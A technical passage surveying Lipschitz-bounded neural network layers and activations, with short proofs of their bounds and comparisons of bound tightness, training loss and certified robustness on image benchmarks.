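If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular, $W$ has orthonormal columns. Otherwise the norm of $W$ can be below 1. For example, suppose $V$ has three unit columns in a plane, with the second and third each at 60 degrees to the first, on opposite sides. Then every $T_{ii}$ is 2 and the largest eigenvalue of $V^\top V$ is 1.5, so the norm of $W$ is $\sqrt{0.75}$, about 0.87.

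### Layers that include the activation

The remaining designs bound a linear map and its activation together. Convex Potential Layers (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), subtract a correction from their input. SDP-based Lipschitz Layers (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues proposed in 2023, generalise the formula to

$$h\mapsto h-2WT^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

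where $T$ is a diagonal matrix such that $T-W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalue. CPL uses $T=\|W\|_2^2\,I$. SLL uses $T_{ii}=\sum_j|(W^\top W)_{ij}|\,q_j/q_i$ with trainable positive numbers $q_i$, and setting them all to 1 gives AOL's choice.

LipSDP's slope conditions are enough to prove that these layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let the input change by $\Delta$, the neurons' inputs by $v=W^\top\Delta$ and their outputs by $a$. Then

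$$\|\Delta-2WT^{-1}a\|^2\le\|\Delta\|^2-4\sum_i\frac{a_i(v_i-a_i)}{T_{ii}}\le\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The first inequality replaces $W^\top W$ with $T$ in the squared term, and the second holds because $a_i(v_i-a_i)\ge0$ for ReLU.

Giving each neuron its own $T_{ii}$ can make the layer much less linear. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, CPL turns the second coordinate into $h_2-0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, which is almost linear, while SLL turns it into $h_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)=-|h_2|$.

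Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, introduced the Sandwich layer:

$$h\mapsto\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I .$$

Here $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix, and a Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ from free parameters. The same slope conditions give a short proof. With $p=B^\top\Psi a$, they imply $\|\Psi a\|^2\le\sqrt2\,p\cdot\Delta$. The squared output change is therefore

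$$2\|\Psi a\|^2-2\|p\|^2\le2\sqrt2\,p\cdot\Delta-2\|p\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2-\|\Delta-\sqrt2\,p\|^2\le\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

Wang and Manchester prove that a stack of these layers can represent exactly those feedforward networks that LipSDP certifies at the chosen bound. One such network is the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$, which is given by a layer with $\Psi=I$, $B=(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $A=\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$, followed by the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. In ordinary feedforward form, the network's weight matrices are $(1,1)^\top$ and $(1,-1)$, and the product of their norms is 2. If each matrix had to have norm at most 1, one hidden layer could produce only a ramp of half the slope.

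A Sandwich network also has LipSDP's limitations. With one hidden layer and a bound of 1, it can't compute $x$ on the whole line, because LipSDP's bound is at least 2 for every one-hidden-layer network that does.

### Activations that preserve gradient length

A Lipschitz bound of 1 is valid even if the network's slope never gets near 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that a ReLU network with one output and weight matrices of norm at most 1 can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

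To see why, let $w$ be the row of output weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes just before it. The earlier layers can't stretch anything, so a total slope of 1 requires $\|wD\|=\|w\|=1$, or

$$\sum_i(1-D_{ii}^2)\,w_i^2=0 .$$

Every neuron with a nonzero output weight must therefore be active for almost every input, which makes that ReLU layer linear. The same argument then applies to the previous layer.

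ReLU networks whose weight matrices are limited to norm 1 cannot represent even $|x|$. Written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, it requires two matrices whose norms multiply to 2, so limiting both norms to 1 leaves $|x|/2$. The theorem covers only networks that alternate norm-limited matrices with activations, so it does not apply to CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers. A CPL layer with one neuron and $W=1$ computes $h-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)=-|h|$, and LipSDP certifies a bound of 1 for $|x|$.

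Anil and colleagues instead change the activation. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin sorts pairs, and FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. With MaxMin, $|x|$ needs only matrices of norm 1:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\Big(\frac{x}{\sqrt2},-\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\Big)\;\mapsto\;\Big(\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2},-\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2}\Big)\;\mapsto\;|x| .$$

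*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2019) proves that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region if the weights satisfy limits based on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It leaves open whether this holds when each matrix's spectral norm is limited instead. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks.

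Each output of a sorting activation can depend on several neurons, so LipSDP's condition on each neuron's slope doesn't apply. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives replacement conditions. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is still a valid upper bound, but sorting alone doesn't make it tight. In Splittgerber's MaxMin networks, whose weights had no orthogonality constraint, this product was 1.4 to 2.3 times the true Lipschitz constant.

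The cosine-sine pair also preserves length. It replaces each value $x_i$ with $\cos x_i$ and $\sin x_i$, and its Jacobian $J$ satisfies

$$J^\top J=\mathrm{diag}(\sin^2x_i+\cos^2x_i)=I$$

by the Pythagorean identity. The map is therefore a local isometry: it preserves the length of every tiny change. It doesn't preserve all distances, since 0 and $2\pi$ have the same cosine and sine. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* adds a trainable scale $\lambda$ and uses $\lambda\cos(x/\lambda)$ and $\lambda\sin(x/\lambda)$, which have the same property.

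The pair doubles the number of values, so the next matrix usually has to discard some directions, and the bound can still be loose. For example, copying $x$ to two neurons and subtracting their cosines gives $\cos x-\cos x=0$. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer product is 2.

### How much of the bound networks reach

Anil and colleagues trained ReLU and GroupSort networks on MNIST with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. Across the training images, the ReLU network's steepest slope was closer to 8 than to 10, while the GroupSort network came much nearer to the bound. In an ordinary network, almost no ReLU was active for more than 40% of the images, but under the tightest bounds about 10% were always active and so added no nonlinearity.

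A second experiment gives lower bounds using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance needed to move one distribution onto another. It also equals the largest difference in average output that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two distributions. Anil and colleagues chose distributions exactly 1 apart and trained networks with a certified bound of 1 to maximise this difference. A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't produce a difference above $L$, so, apart from sampling error, the difference each network achieves is a lower bound on its constant.

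| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FullSort's bound is essentially exact, and MaxMin's is at most 1.4 times the true constant. Based on the scores, ReLU's bound could be up to about twice the true constant, but the gap may be smaller because the score is an average slope and the network may be steeper in places. Greater depth raised the scores for ReLU and MaxMin, whereas in ordinary networks it makes the bound looser. Here the product bound stays at 1 at any depth, and extra layers help the network fit the steep target.

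The choice of weight constraint mattered too. Anil and colleagues estimated the distance between MNIST images and the output of an image generator, using three-layer networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1. A ReLU network scored 0.95 with spectral normalisation and 1.40 with orthonormal weights. Replacing ReLU with sorting in groups of nine raised these scores to 1.70 and 2.31, respectively. The distance is therefore at least about 2.31, so the ReLU network with spectral normalisation used on average no more than about 41% of the slope its bound allowed.

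Wang and Manchester compared the designs by training each network to fit a square wave, a function of one input that jumps between 0 and 1. No network with a finite Lipschitz constant can fit the jumps exactly, so training pushes each network to be as steep as its bound permits. They gave every network eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters, and searched for the steepest slope by gradient ascent on pairs of points. The table gives the tightness of each network's bound.

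| Certified bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

At a bound of 1, the individual AOL, orthogonal and Sandwich layers reached at least 99.1% of their own bounds, so the 23% to 26% shortfall of the AOL and orthogonal networks came from how the layers combined. One layer's steepest direction may not match the next layer's, or the required ReLUs may not all be on for the same input. The Sandwich network's certified bound of 1 was nearly exact, but its weight matrices had a layer product of 65.9. Someone who had only the weights and multiplied their norms would therefore overestimate the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 66.

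These experiments used ReLU by default, which puts orthogonal layers at a disadvantage. They would probably do better with MaxMin. All the networks also had the same depth, and training an image classifier is less likely to push its slope up to the allowed maximum. Losch and colleagues found tightness of 81% and 85% for orthogonal networks on TinyImageNet, which is better evidence for classifiers, though it comes from a harder search.

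### Comparing losses under the same bound

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* compares six networks by the training loss they reach under the same certified bound. It does not measure their slopes. The networks have layers of width 100 and are trained on MNIST classification at ten bounds from 10 to 100. Two of them, one with cosine-sine pairs and one with ReLU, have no built-in limit and are instead trained with a penalty on the layer product.

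The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. The table also gives the typical lead each loss implies for the correct class, assuming one rival class accounts for most of the loss.

| Network | Loss at bound 10 | Lead | Loss at bound 100 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-sine, penalty | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | 7.5 | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ | 18.6 |
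| ReLU, penalty | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | 5.7 | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 18.0 |
| Sandwich | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | 7.7 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | 17.7 |
| CPL | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 8.1 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 15.0 |
| SLL | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | 7.8 | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 13.0 |
| AOL | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | 4.1 | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | 12.1 |

Large differences in loss can correspond to small differences in lead. At a bound of 100, the cosine-sine network's loss is 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's, but its lead is only about 5% larger. Plain ReLU with a penalty also beats Sandwich at the three largest bounds, so a complicated layer isn't necessary when the bound is large.

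A lower loss suggests that a network uses more of its bound, because larger leads require steeper slopes. If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart and have leads $m_1$ and $m_2$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least $(m_1+m_2)/(\sqrt2\,d)$. With leads of 7.5 and a distance of 5, the constant is at least 2.1, against an upper bound of 10. With leads of 18.6 and the same distance, it is at least 5.3, against an upper bound of 100. These lower bounds are too far below the upper bounds to prove much about tightness.

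Other differences could also explain the ranking. The cosine-sine layers have about twice as many weights after the first matrix, and some designs may simply be easier to optimise. The classification test leaves out MaxMin and FullSort, which scored highest in Anil and colleagues' experiments, because they took too long to run. Test accuracies were almost equal on MNIST, which is an easy task.

The second test uses autoencoders, which compress each MNIST image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks have a bound of 1 in a norm that they learn during training. An autoencoder that reproduced a continuous family of images perfectly would need a constant of at least 1, since it would leave differences between those images unchanged. The baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, whose constant is exactly 1. These are the training errors per pixel, in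 thousandths:

| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Cosine-sine, penalty | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| CPL | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |

Across five sizes, the cosine-sine network's error was 12% to 24% below PCA's, while the other methods barely matched PCA or did worse. The other methods' bounds could still have been tight. A network that copied PCA's projection would have slope 1 and a tightness of 100%, but a higher error than the cosine-sine network. The cosine-sine network's advantage may therefore come from the nonlinear functions it can represent.

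### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

*LipNeXt* (2026) compares recent networks with built-in bounds. The table gives some of the earlier results that it lists, with Euclidean radii.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | VRA, 36/255 | VRA, 72/255 | VRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, 236 million parameters | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
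| TinyImageNet | BRONet (2025), 75 million parameters | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

LipNeXt's own networks improve on all these figures except AOL's 49.0%. The best VRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 is thus above 64.8%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo.

Tightness on a toy problem is an unreliable basis for ranking designs. AOL had the loosest bounds on the square wave at 5 and 10, yet it certifies more CIFAR-10 images than SLL at the two larger radii.

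Brau and colleagues point out that VRA is a lower bound on the share of images that a network classifies correctly and robustly. Clean accuracy is an upper bound on that share. For the SLL network on CIFAR-10, the true share is therefore between 64.8% and 73.3% at a radius of 36/255, so a perfect certificate could raise VRA by at most 8.5 percentage points. At a radius of 108/255, it could raise VRA by up to 26 points.

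Attacks narrow this range. Wang and Manchester tested one set of Sandwich networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and certified a separately trained set.

| Data | Measurement | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | under attack | 56.5% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | certified | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| TinyImageNet | under attack | 35.0% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 21.4% |
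| TinyImageNet | certified | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

The certified networks normalise their last layer but not their inputs, so subtracting one row from another would be misleading. At the smallest radius, the TinyImageNet networks keep 85% of their clean accuracy under attack and 74% with certificates. At the largest radius, they keep 61% and 40%. Part of the gap between the attack and certificate figures may come from using one global Lipschitz constant for every image.

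Certificates computed for each image can recover some of the difference. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests such a method on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The method raises verified accuracy by 2% to 11.5% over SDP-CROWN, an earlier verifier, with a similar amount of computation. These networks were therefore robust on some images that SDP-CROWN couldn't certify.

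The fixed bound also affects clean accuracy. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester found that every design except AOL could beat an ordinary convolutional network on clean images with a well-chosen bound. Too small a bound lowered clean accuracy, but the smallest bounds gave every design except AOL its best accuracy under the larger attacks.
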